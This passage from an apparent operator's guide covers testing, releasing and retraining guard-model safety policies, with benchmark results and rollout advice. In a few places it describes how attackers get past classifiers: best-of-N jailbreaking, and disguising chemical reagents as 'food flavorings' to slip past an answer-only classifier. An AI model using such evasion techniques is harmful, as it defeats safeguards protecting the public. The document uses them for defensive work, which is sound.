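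If so, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's. YuFeng-XGuard scores higher but would still wrongly flag about half of the permitted texts. The Alibaba team designed both tests and trained YuFeng-XGuard on the same three kinds of edit, so an operator shouldn't expect better results with its own rules.

### Removing only the violated rule

A stricter test deletes the one rule that a text breaks and leaves the rest of the policy in place. The text no longer breaks any rule, so the correct verdict is "safe". If the model still flags the text, it based its verdict on something other than the policy.

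Li and colleagues ran this test on conversations from DynaBench. The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the version that reasons first, and only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, the one of the three trained to enforce custom policies.

The 64% probably overstates how well Qwen3-4B follows rule changes. With the full policy in the prompt, the model's F1 was only 27%, so it must have missed many of the violations before any rule was removed. A model that called everything safe would get a perfect score on the removal half of this test. Each conversation should therefore count as correct only if the model flags it when the rule is in the prompt and passes it when the rule is removed.

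The reasoning model and DynaGuard-8B are easier to compare because they had similar F1 scores with the full policy, at 55% and 57%. A difference in how often they flag content would not easily explain the gap between 82% and 36%.

Li and colleagues also removed the whole policy. All three models then labeled almost everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. So DynaGuard does use the policy, but apparently not always the relevant rule. It seems to flag a conversation that looks like a violation as long as the prompt contains some list of rules.

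Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that existing models fall short, because they offer a rival model, LPG. Some conversations may also have broken a second rule that the dataset's labels missed, so "unsafe" would still have been correct. But these errors would affect all three models, so they don't account for the difference between them.

This test suits operators because it needs almost no new labels, but it requires some care with YuFeng-XGuard. Deleting a new category removes the rule, while deleting a rewritten definition of Medicine restores the built-in one, so the correct verdict may then be "Medicine".

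### Reordering the rules

The order of the rules shouldn't matter unless the policy says it does, for example by stating that the first matching rule wins. Li and colleagues shuffled the lists of rules in GuardSet-X, the other set of policy violations they used, and compared the verdicts:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
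| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, about 7 points. LPG's developers stress this figure, but the last column shows that DynaGuard's verdicts were more consistent than those of Qwen3-4B without reasoning. GuardReasoner-3B was the least consistent of all, yet its accuracy rose, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that shuffling improved it.

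Inserting a rule at the top of a policy moves every other rule down one place. Because the classifier is sensitive to rule order, this could change its verdicts on subjects the operator did not mean to affect. A test of a new rule about counterfeit goods should therefore include some texts about weapons and self-harm.

### Rewording a rule without changing its meaning

Operators often tidy the wording of a policy without intending to change what it prohibits. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether this is safe. The models in the study judged records of AI agents' actions rather than chat messages, but the task is similar because the model still reads a policy and a text, then answers "safe" or "unsafe".

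Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions from their rules into a separate section at the start. Three people checked each rewrite for changes in six respects, including its scope, exceptions and tolerance for risk. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

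Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the disagreement between those runs. The table's three middle columns show percentage points above that baseline.

| Model | Same prompt rerun | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
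| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions did the most damage for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. For Gemini, changing the sentence structure was worse. Without the baseline for ordinary variation between runs, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable model in the main group. That variation accounted for most of its changed verdicts.

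The models Weng and colleagues tested clearly use the policy. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions did, and nearly all of those changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the models react to real changes and meaningless ones "with comparable strength". But the models aren't precise enough for an operator to assume that a cosmetic edit is harmless.

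For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest and newest of the models, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, which is encouraging. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", with a summary score of 0.54 out of 1. The entire deduction comes from the 31% of its changed verdicts that were on clear cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. Since the rewrites caused no extra changes overall, the rating seems to penalize the model for random variation, which is a real fault but not the same as sensitivity to wording.

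A changed verdict can also correct a mistake. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the model labeled the refusal unsafe in every run. After the exceptions were moved to the front, the model labeled it safe, although the rewording gave it no good reason to change the verdict.

Even text that isn't part of the rules can affect verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes from a review committee to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly towards "unsafe". Some of these changes are variation between runs, but it is still sensible to keep version numbers in the operator's records and out of the prompt.

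The models' ranking also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller models under the main policy and the least steady under a second one. Operators therefore have to run the rewording test on their own rules.

Stable verdicts alone aren't evidence that a model follows the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) added rationales and then further details to a policy, and found that 95% of one model's verdicts and 96% of another's stayed the same across all versions. The short version may already have been clear enough, or the models may have made little use of the additions. The test also used random posts, most of which probably broke no rule under any wording. A rewording test is informative only alongside a test in which the verdicts should change.

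### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

Real policies contain rules that depend on each other. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a benchmark that adds this difficulty in stages. It has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies:

- **Independent rules.** The policy has about 16 rules, and the model can judge each one separately. Some are on the same subject as the conversation but don't apply to it.
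- **Dependent rules.** The policy grows to about 29 rules. Exceptions can waive a rule, and conditions can make one stricter. In a conversation about a named person's data, for example, an urgent deadline waives one rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve.
- **A fictional framework.** About 33 rules keep a similar structure but use invented concepts that the policy itself defines, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud.

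The model has to list every rule that the conversation violates, and the strictest score counts only complete matches. Zhang and colleagues tested some models in two ways, giving them either the whole policy or one rule at a time. The table shows the percentage of exact matches:

| Model | Input | Independent rules | Dependent rules | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
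| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | One rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

Judging one rule at a time helped most with exceptions and conditions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model went from 2% to 42% on these, which suggests that it can apply an exception but has trouble matching exceptions to the right rules. Part of the gain came from work done in advance, because each request also included the parts of the policy relevant to that rule. An operator would have to work out those links, then pay for about 29 requests per conversation instead of one. Splitting up the policy made GPT-5.5 slightly worse on independent rules.

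Zhang and colleagues found that models given independent rules typically erred by matching keywords without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5, for instance, could treat a claim as endorsed by the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or rejected it. With dependent rules, models often applied an exception because one phrase fitted it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. An operator that adds an exception should therefore test the model on texts that nearly qualify for it.

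These results date from June 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since, so the scores for the strongest models are probably out of date. Extra reasoning also helps. GPT-5.5 gained 14.5 points on the fictional framework when it moved from low to very high reasoning effort, on a score that also counts near matches. But few operators could afford that much reasoning on every message, so the gpt-oss-safeguard results are a better guide for most of them.

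### Whether exact matching is too harsh

A guard model usually only has to decide whether to block a text, and finding one violated rule is enough. Conversations in SafePyramid violate about six rules on average. If a model found each of six violations 70% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one and block the conversation more than 99.9% of the time, but would find all six only 12% of the time.

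The exact-match figures also understate how well the models judge individual rules. On the fictional framework, GPT-5.5's errors equaled 31% of the rules that either it or the answer key marked as violated. That is at least two mistakes among 33 rules, so the model may have judged up to 94% of them correctly.

Some of those mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels, and experts checked a sample. If 99% of the labels were correct and the errors were independent, only 72% of answer keys covering 33 rules each would be completely correct. Zhang and colleagues didn't test trained people on the task, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

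The objection is therefore fair for an operator that only blocks or allows. It matters less for one that sends different violations to different teams or tells users which rule they broke. A block-or-allow score would also test an edit poorly in this benchmark. If the model ignored a new exception, the conversation would usually still break five other rules, so "block" would still be correct. In real traffic, a text is more likely to break one rule or none, so the same mistake would wrongly block it.

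Scoring only the edited rule avoids both problems. The operator can use texts that no other rule covers and check whether each verdict is correct before and after the change.

### The same image under two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* applies this kind of before-and-after scoring to images. Its benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is permitted under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching diagram, while a policy for families might block it.

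The benchmark's policy shift score is based on pairs of cases with the same image and the same kind of risk but opposite correct verdicts. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. A model that never changes its verdict scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25.

Many models scored far below random guessing. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 59.2 and a shift score of 3.2. The paper takes this as evidence that recognizing risky content and following a changed policy are different abilities. The F1 is weak support for this claim, because the model's accuracy was 52%, and a model can get an F1 near 60 on this benchmark just by flagging most images.

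The paper's results on UnsafeBench, an image benchmark with one fixed policy, are a better comparison. SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B had an F1 of 62.4, almost as high as the 64.1 of PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the paper's own model. The UnsafeBench results barely reflect the difference in their shift scores, which were 4.0 for SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B and 72.1 for PolicyShiftGuard-7B.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) scored models under five policies. Its own model, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, scored from 20 under one policy to 70 under another, so even a test of changed policies can mislead if it uses only one or two.

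PolicyShiftGuard-7B still has trouble with new policies. Its F1 was 86.8 on the family of policies it trained on and 67.0 on policies held out of training. The new policies were no harder for people, whose accuracy was 88% on the first set and 90% on the second. The model's shift score fell much less than its F1, from 73.8 to 70.4. Larger general models had lower shift scores, with 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and 45.5 for GPT-5.4.

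### A minimum test set for one rule change

An operator can combine these tests in a small test set of its own. *SingGuard* sorts its training examples into four groups by their correct label before and after a rule edit, and the same groups work for testing.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant used to block every answer that said where to buy a prescription medicine. The new rule blocks only answers that recommend a seller who doesn't ask for a prescription, or that coach users to mislead a doctor into writing one. The operator writes or collects 30 texts for each group:

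| Old label | New label | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Violates | Violates | "Skip the doctor. This site posts sleeping pills to anyone who pays." |
| Violates | Safe | "Any licensed pharmacy can fill your prescription, including online." |
| Safe | Violates | "Tell the doctor you haven't slept for weeks, even if it isn't true." |
| Safe | Safe | "A pharmacist can tell you whether two medicines interact." |

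People should assign the labels, and no other rule in the policy should cover these texts. Some of the newly permitted texts should look alarming, because Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that models are most likely to fail on those. If an edit only narrows a rule, no text becomes a new violation, so the operator can use those 30 places for more newly permitted texts.

The operator then runs the texts through the exact prompt, threshold and software that the product will use:

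| Run | Requests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 120 | Old labels |
| New rule, three times | 360 | New labels, with little variation between runs |
| New rule deleted, using only the 60 texts that violate it | 60 | Safe |
| Rules in two other orders | 240 | New labels |
| New rule in two other wordings, one with its exceptions moved | 240 | New labels |

That is 1,020 requests, or about four minutes at a quarter of a second each. For YuFeng-XGuard's built-in categories, the operator should skip the deletion run. The operator should also add a few dozen texts on unrelated subjects, such as weapons, and compare the model's verdicts on them before and after the edit.

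The operator should calculate the follow rate separately for newly permitted and newly prohibited texts. A model that flags everything on the subject will catch all the newly prohibited texts but fail on all the newly permitted ones, and averaging the two rates would hide that failure. The spillover rate comes from the 60 texts whose label stays the same. Before interpreting that rate or the runs with new orders or wordings, the operator should subtract the variation between the three identical runs.

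Thirty texts per group can show that a rule isn't working, but not that it works well. Testing a rule that guards against serious harm requires more texts, particularly ones that nearly qualify for an exception.

The operator can choose what to try next from the pattern of failures. If the model keeps flagging newly permitted texts, the operator can try neutral labels or written reasoning. If its verdicts depend on the order of the rules or the position of an exception, it may help to send the edited rule and its exceptions together in a separate request. After any of these changes, the operator has to run the whole test set again, because the fix may change verdicts that were correct.

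## Releasing a rule change, watching it, and knowing when to retrain

A rule that passes its tests has worked on a few hundred chosen texts. Real traffic contains messages that nobody thought to write, so an operator should release the change in stages and be able to withdraw it at any of them:

1. Give everything that affects a verdict one joint version.
2. Replay logged messages under the new version.
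3. Have people read a sample of the verdicts that flip.
4. Run the new version silently beside the old one.
5. Release it to a small share of users, then to everyone.
6. Keep the old version ready to load.

### One version for all the parts

A verdict depends on the rule text, the thresholds, the prompt template, the model, and the code that turns scores into actions. If an operator versions these separately, it can end up running a combination that nobody tested. Alibaba's widened weapons rule, for example, would have changed nothing if released without a lower threshold. A joint record might look like this:

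```
release           2026-12-05-b
rule text         medicine, version 7
thresholds        medicine 0.55, others unchanged
prompt template   version 3
model             YuFeng-XGuard 8B, checksum of the weights
decision code     version 12
previous release  2026-11-20-a
```

The software should log the release name with every verdict. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the operator can then find the messages and accounts it affected.

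In ROOST's Coop, one rule condition contains a score threshold and the ID of the Zentropi labeler version that holds the policy text. An operator can change both in one edit and undo both by restoring the old condition. The ID identifies the policy but not the underlying model, so the operator should record the model separately. Rule text needs the same protection as code, because anyone who can edit it can switch off the screening.

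### Replaying old traffic

An operator can test a new threshold on past traffic without rerunning the guard model, because the software only has to compare each stored score with the new threshold. This requires logging the scores for every category, since the operator can't tell from final verdicts alone what a different threshold would have done.

A new definition changes the scores themselves, so the model has to score the old messages again. At a quarter of a second each, a million messages would take about 69 hours on a server that handles one at a time. The operator can shorten this by replaying every message on the edited subject but only a random sample of the rest.

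Privacy rules may prevent the replay, because the text is often deleted before the scores. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. An operator with the same schedule could test a new threshold on scores from five years ago, but not a new definition, because that requires the text.

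The surviving text is also a biased sample, because when users delete their chats, only the flagged ones stay in the archive. The archive is still good for testing a looser rule, since the old version flagged every text that the looser one would release. It is poor for testing a stricter rule, because the texts that would newly count as violations were not flagged before and are among those deleted.

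Some moderation products automate the replay. Moderation API has a "Simulate" button that runs draft rules on recent history and counts how many items they would allow, review or reject. If a change newly rejects 500 messages and newly allows 500 others, the totals stay the same, so the operator also needs a list of the items whose outcomes changed.

### Reading the flips

Suppose the pharmacy replays a million messages under its new rule on medicines, and 4,000 verdicts change. People label a random 400 of those messages and find that the new verdict is wrong for 60, or 15%. The 95% margin of error is

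$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The true share of wrong flips is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%, which is 460 to 740 of the 4,000. With only two possible verdicts, the old version was right wherever the new one is wrong. The change corrects about 3,400 verdicts and spoils about 600.

That looks like a good trade, but the operator should split the flips by direction before accepting it. The sample might divide like this:

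| Direction | Flips | Sampled | Wrong | Estimated wrong flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly blocked | 3,000 | 300 | 20 | 200 |
| Newly allowed | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 400 |

Four in ten of the newly allowed messages are violations. If the operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, those 400 misses are as bad as 3,600 false alarms, while the rule prevents only 600 false alarms by correctly releasing the other messages. The operator should keep the stricter half of the edit and rewrite the exception.

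Some flips aren't caused by the edit, because verdicts vary between identical runs. Even the lowest rate in Weng and colleagues' reruns, 0.7%, would produce 7,000 flips in a million messages, more than the whole change in this example. A guard model that returns the probability of its first token should vary much less, and the operator can check this by running the old version twice on the same messages and comparing the verdicts.

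Reading flips also can't reveal messages whose verdict should have changed but didn't. The operator has to check the unchanged verdicts for these, starting with messages on the subject of the rule change.

### Silent running and gradual release

Replayed messages are old, and the operator may have deleted many of them, so the next stage uses live traffic. In Coop, a rule with the status "Background" runs on all incoming content and records what it matches, but triggers no action. According to ROOST, analysts can edit Background rules but not Live ones, so they can experiment without affecting users.

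ezrules' *Creating rules*, a guide to a rules engine, suggests a silent run of about one full business day before comparing the results with production. A day is enough to reveal a flood of false alarms on a busy service. It is too short for rare violations, or for a homework tutor whose traffic changes at weekends and before exams. Anthropic ran one of its classifiers silently for a month, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report.

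A silent run can't show whether people who are blocked will rephrase the question, complain or leave. The operator will see this only after releasing the rule to some users. The operator should assign whole accounts, rather than individual messages, to the new version. Otherwise a user could get two different answers to the same question, and an attacker could resend a message until it reached the looser version. Attackers use a similar technique that Anthropic describes, called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which they send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through.

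If a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day and 1% of them are violations, releasing a rule to 1% of its traffic covers about 1,000 messages and 10 violations a day. The operator would quickly notice malformed output or a jump in blocking, but not a modest fall in recall.

A rollback should restore the whole previous release, because pairing the old rule text with the new threshold would create another untested combination. The operator may also have to restore deleted posts and lift bans, since loading the old version doesn't undo actions already taken. If people are exploiting a loophole in the old version, sending the affected category to human review is better than rolling back.

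### When the model changes and the rules don't

An operator can also get new verdicts without editing anything, because a vendor's update to the guard model can shift its scores.

OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that custom policies based on the category scores "may need recalibration over time", because it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI announced a model that added harm categories and had newly calibrated scores, meant to reflect how likely a text was to match each category. The change was an improvement, but an operator that switched to the new model and kept its old thresholds would have been enforcing a different policy from that day.

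An operator can avoid unexpected model changes by using a dated version, such as the `omni-moderation-2024-09-26` listed on OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page. An operator that uses `omni-moderation-latest` may not find the change in its own logs, because the model field in the guide's sample output contains only that name. It can detect updates by sending the same 200 texts every day and comparing the scores. OpenAI doesn't charge for the service, so this costs almost nothing.

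After an update, the operator should run its labeled examples through the new model and repeat the threshold sweep. For a quick fix, it can pick the threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before. This keeps the number of blocked messages steady while people label examples, although different messages may be blocked.

### Correcting a fixed classifier from its internal state

Some classifiers don't accept written rules, and others don't follow them reliably. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a way to change such a classifier's verdicts without changing its weights or prompt. The method trains a small add-on to predict when the classifier will disagree with the operator's policy.

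The method, RCV for short, reads the classifier's internal state as it gives its verdict, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers depending on the model. A probe, here a logistic regression with a few thousand parameters, uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the verdict is right under the operator's policy. If the probability is below 0.5, the software reverses the verdict. This can work because the classifier started as a general language model, and its internal state may still contain information that safety training trained it not to use.

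RCV uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, since the first kind can be wrong only by missing a violation and the second only by blocking something harmless. Suppose that 90% of the items with a certain probe score have a "safe" verdict, which is right 95% of the time, while the "unsafe" verdicts at that score are right only 40% of the time. A single calibration for both would report

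$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895$$

and the software would keep "unsafe" verdicts that are wrong more often than right. In practice, the separate probes account for nearly all of the benefit. Once the probes were separate, also calibrating them separately changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, produced the reference labels by applying a written policy to every item. In the table, "missed violations caught" is the share of violations the classifier missed but RCV then blocked.

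| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with policy labels | Missed violations caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
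| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

RCV's best result, for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, would look worse in ordinary traffic. If its rates carried over to 100,000 messages with 1,000 violations, RCV would wrongly block about 6,900 more messages and catch at most 810 more violations. An operator would need to recalibrate the probes on its own traffic first.

The closest test to a rule change added one clause, which counts an assistant's promise to help with a harmful request as a violation even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had no training on this clause, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall was about 12 points lower for it than for familiar rules. RCV raised recall on the clause to within 1.8 points of their recall on familiar rules, but a gap remained on WildGuardMix.

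Because a model supplied the reference labels, Sandoval and Topcu also checked the results against human labels. Agreement with the human labels rose in four of the six combinations and fell in two. WildGuard's agreement on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%, although the starting figure was inflated because WildGuard had been trained on some of those items. The method also needs many labels, so an operator can't apply a new policy just by typing it in. The initial probes used roughly 9,000 to 13,000 labeled exchanges per dataset.

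### Using the same probes to watch for drift

An operator can also use the probes to detect changes in its traffic. The software counts how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict is low, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and raises an alarm when low estimates become persistently more common. This doesn't require labels.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on recorded traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. They gradually mixed in examples from a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on, until the new category made up 30% of the stream. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 messages from that category would have arrived. The alarm is useful against a sudden surge, but a new kind of fraud that made up 0.5% of messages might never trigger it.

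The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any drift. A simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with that from an earlier period, caught all 100 campaigns slightly later (at 13.4%) and had no false alarms. An operator that only wants an alarm could start with the simpler monitor, which doesn't require internal access.

RCV's stronger feature is its procedure for repairing the probes after an alarm. The operator labels 300 recent items, refits the probes, and accepts the update if recall and wrongful blocking on a separate set of 300 are within 5 points of their earlier levels. If the update fails, the operator can label more, up to four batches. This succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels per episode. Some of these were hardly repairs, because the update improved recall in only 44 of the 79, and the others were already close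 enough to pass. In 13 episodes, no update passed even when Sandoval and Topcu used all the labeled data available.

They then fine-tuned the classifier itself for one of those 13. Its recall rose by about 6 points, but it blocked too many harmless items in four of five training runs. Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model brought all five runs within the limits. The original classifier with a refitted probe also passed on a larger test set, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary. The original classifier had failed earlier partly because the smaller test set contained only a few dozen violations.

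RCV depends on reading the classifier's internal state, so it suits an operator that hosts its own model. Using only the classifier's score cut the share of missed violations caught on PKU-SafeRLHF from 70% to 22% for Llama Guard 3 and from 38% to 6% for WildGuard. Most missed violations have confident "safe" scores, which give a probe little information.

### Retraining from written rules

Retraining can use generated examples instead of thousands collected by hand. Anthropic lists what is allowed and what isn't in a document it calls a constitution, then uses language models to generate training examples from it. The rules remain readable and editable, but an edit takes effect only after Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

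*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced this approach to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety measures. The first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the extra compute in the version they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that version, a probe screens every exchange by reading the main model's internal state as it writes its answer. This takes almost no extra compute because the main model has already computed that state. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the software combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

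The classifier reads the question and answer together. Earlier versions judged them separately, and attackers evaded them by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. The table compares four designs. Attackers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a bypass counted as serious only if it worked on more than five of the eight target questions.

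| Design | Relative compute | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

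Anthropic's summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, estimates that screening traffic to Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to compute. It also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, based on comparing the new 0.05% rate with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. On the like-for-like figures in the table, refusals fell by about a third from the older design, and both intermediate designs refused less. The 0.05% covers all refused queries, presumably including some harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate on harmless queries should be lower.

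The evidence on security is good but weaker than the ranking suggests. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Still, more than 1,700 hours of attacks uncovered no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions, which is much stronger evidence than exists for most guard models.

Retraining makes sense here because the subject is narrow, the rules are fairly stable, a miss could be catastrophic, and attackers keep inventing new ways to disguise their requests. A written rule can forbid help with nerve agents, but it can't enable a model to recognize every cipher or riddle someone might use to ask for it. But the probe reads the internal state of one particular main model, so changing the main model means training a new probe even if no rule has changed.

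### How long retraining takes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked nearly all biology questions and sent users to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the rule over "several weeks". Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how many such requests the classifier now misses.

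The other change made a classifier stricter. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two and a half weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Retraining, like editing a rule, can therefore affect how a classifier handles neighboring subjects.

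The training run may be the quickest part of retraining. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned their classifier on 480 examples in about six minutes on one GPU. Most of the remaining work (writing clear rules, labeling examples, checking the flips) is also necessary when an operator edits a prompt. Skipping that work makes editing much faster than retraining, but the operator won't know whether the edit worked.

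### Choosing between editing and retraining

| | Edit rules or thresholds | Refit probes, as in RCV | Retrain from written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Minutes to edit, plus testing and release | A few hundred labels for a typical repair, thousands for a new policy | Weeks in Anthropic's two cases |
| Running cost | The model reads the rules with every message, unless the server reuses that work | Almost nothing beyond the classifier | About 1% extra compute in Anthropic's newest design |
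| Reliability | Varies by model and by edit, and is weakest when a rule contradicts training | Higher agreement in six of six tests, but with reference labels from one model | Strong against determined attackers on a narrow subject |
| Access needed | A model that follows runtime rules, or usable scores | The classifier's internal state | Trainable weights, and the main model's internal state for the cheapest design |

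Editing is the sensible first choice for most changes, since it is easy to reverse and the operator learns something from each attempt. Several signs suggest that it has stopped working:

- The model keeps flagging newly permitted texts after two or three clear rewrites, neutral labels and written reasoning.
- Each new exception fixes one group of texts and breaks another.
- Violations and permitted texts have such similar scores that moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.
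- The model misses violations because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them, as with a new cryptographic attack.
- Attackers keep getting the same prohibited content through in new disguises.
- Refitting a probe on more labels no longer improves recall on held-out texts.

An operator may also want to retrain just to save money. If a rule hasn't changed for a year and applies to every message, a small classifier trained on it could be cheaper to run than a model that reads the rule each time.

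Before retraining, two people should independently label the failed texts using the written rule. If they often disagree, the operator should fix the rule first, because training on their labels would make the classifier inconsistent too. If they agree, their labels can become training data, along with those from earlier flip reviews. The operator should keep some of these labels for testing. Since the new classifier may take weeks, the operator can send the affected category to human review in the meantime.

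## Who may change the rules and what they must record

When safety rules are text and numbers outside the weights, changing them no longer requires a training run or training expertise. A product manager at the pharmacy can rewrite or delete the rule on medicines in minutes, and the change applies to the next message.

Supporters think this benefits the people who live under the rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that it turns moderation from a machine-learning problem into a policy-writing one, which many more people have the skills to solve. Moderators can read, dispute and correct a written rule. A small forum can enforce its own standards instead of borrowing a large platform's, and a company can write different rules for each region without maintaining a separate classifier for each.

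Critics worry that somebody will weaken a protection quietly, because one person can edit a prompt alone, whereas retraining is slow enough that several people usually know about it. They also worry about censorship, a risk that developers of these tools raise themselves. Ding and colleagues warn that FlexGuard could make censorship easier, or help people find its decision boundaries and evade them. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a 2023 Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavored political, social or religious speech. A cheaper and more accurate model could make such systems more effective.

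The proposed remedies offer little protection against censorship. Ding and colleagues recommend rate limits, monitoring for systematic probing, and human oversight of borderline cases. These help against outsiders who probe the model, but a government running its own copy would control the rate limits and appoint the reviewers. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest licenses that prohibit mass surveillance, but concede that these are hard to enforce. A company can do more to stop its rules from being quietly weakened, because it decides who can edit them.

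### How Microsoft controls the weakening of its filters

Microsoft sells access to AI models through its Azure cloud service and screens prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Its classifiers rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older version of its web portal, sets out who can choose each setting:

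| Severity blocked | Who can choose it |
|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | Any customer |
| Medium and high (the default) | Any customer |
| High only | Any customer |
| None, but the software still returns labels | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| None | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

Only "managed customers" can apply for that approval, and the guide says it is not currently possible to become one. Most new customers therefore can't stop the software from blocking high-severity content. Customers once needed approval even to limit blocking to high-severity content, according to older Microsoft support text quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s content management policy triggered wrongly*.

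Any customer can also turn off the separate classifier that detects jailbreaks, so less is fixed than it seems. Turning it off makes it easier for users to get past the main model's own safety training.

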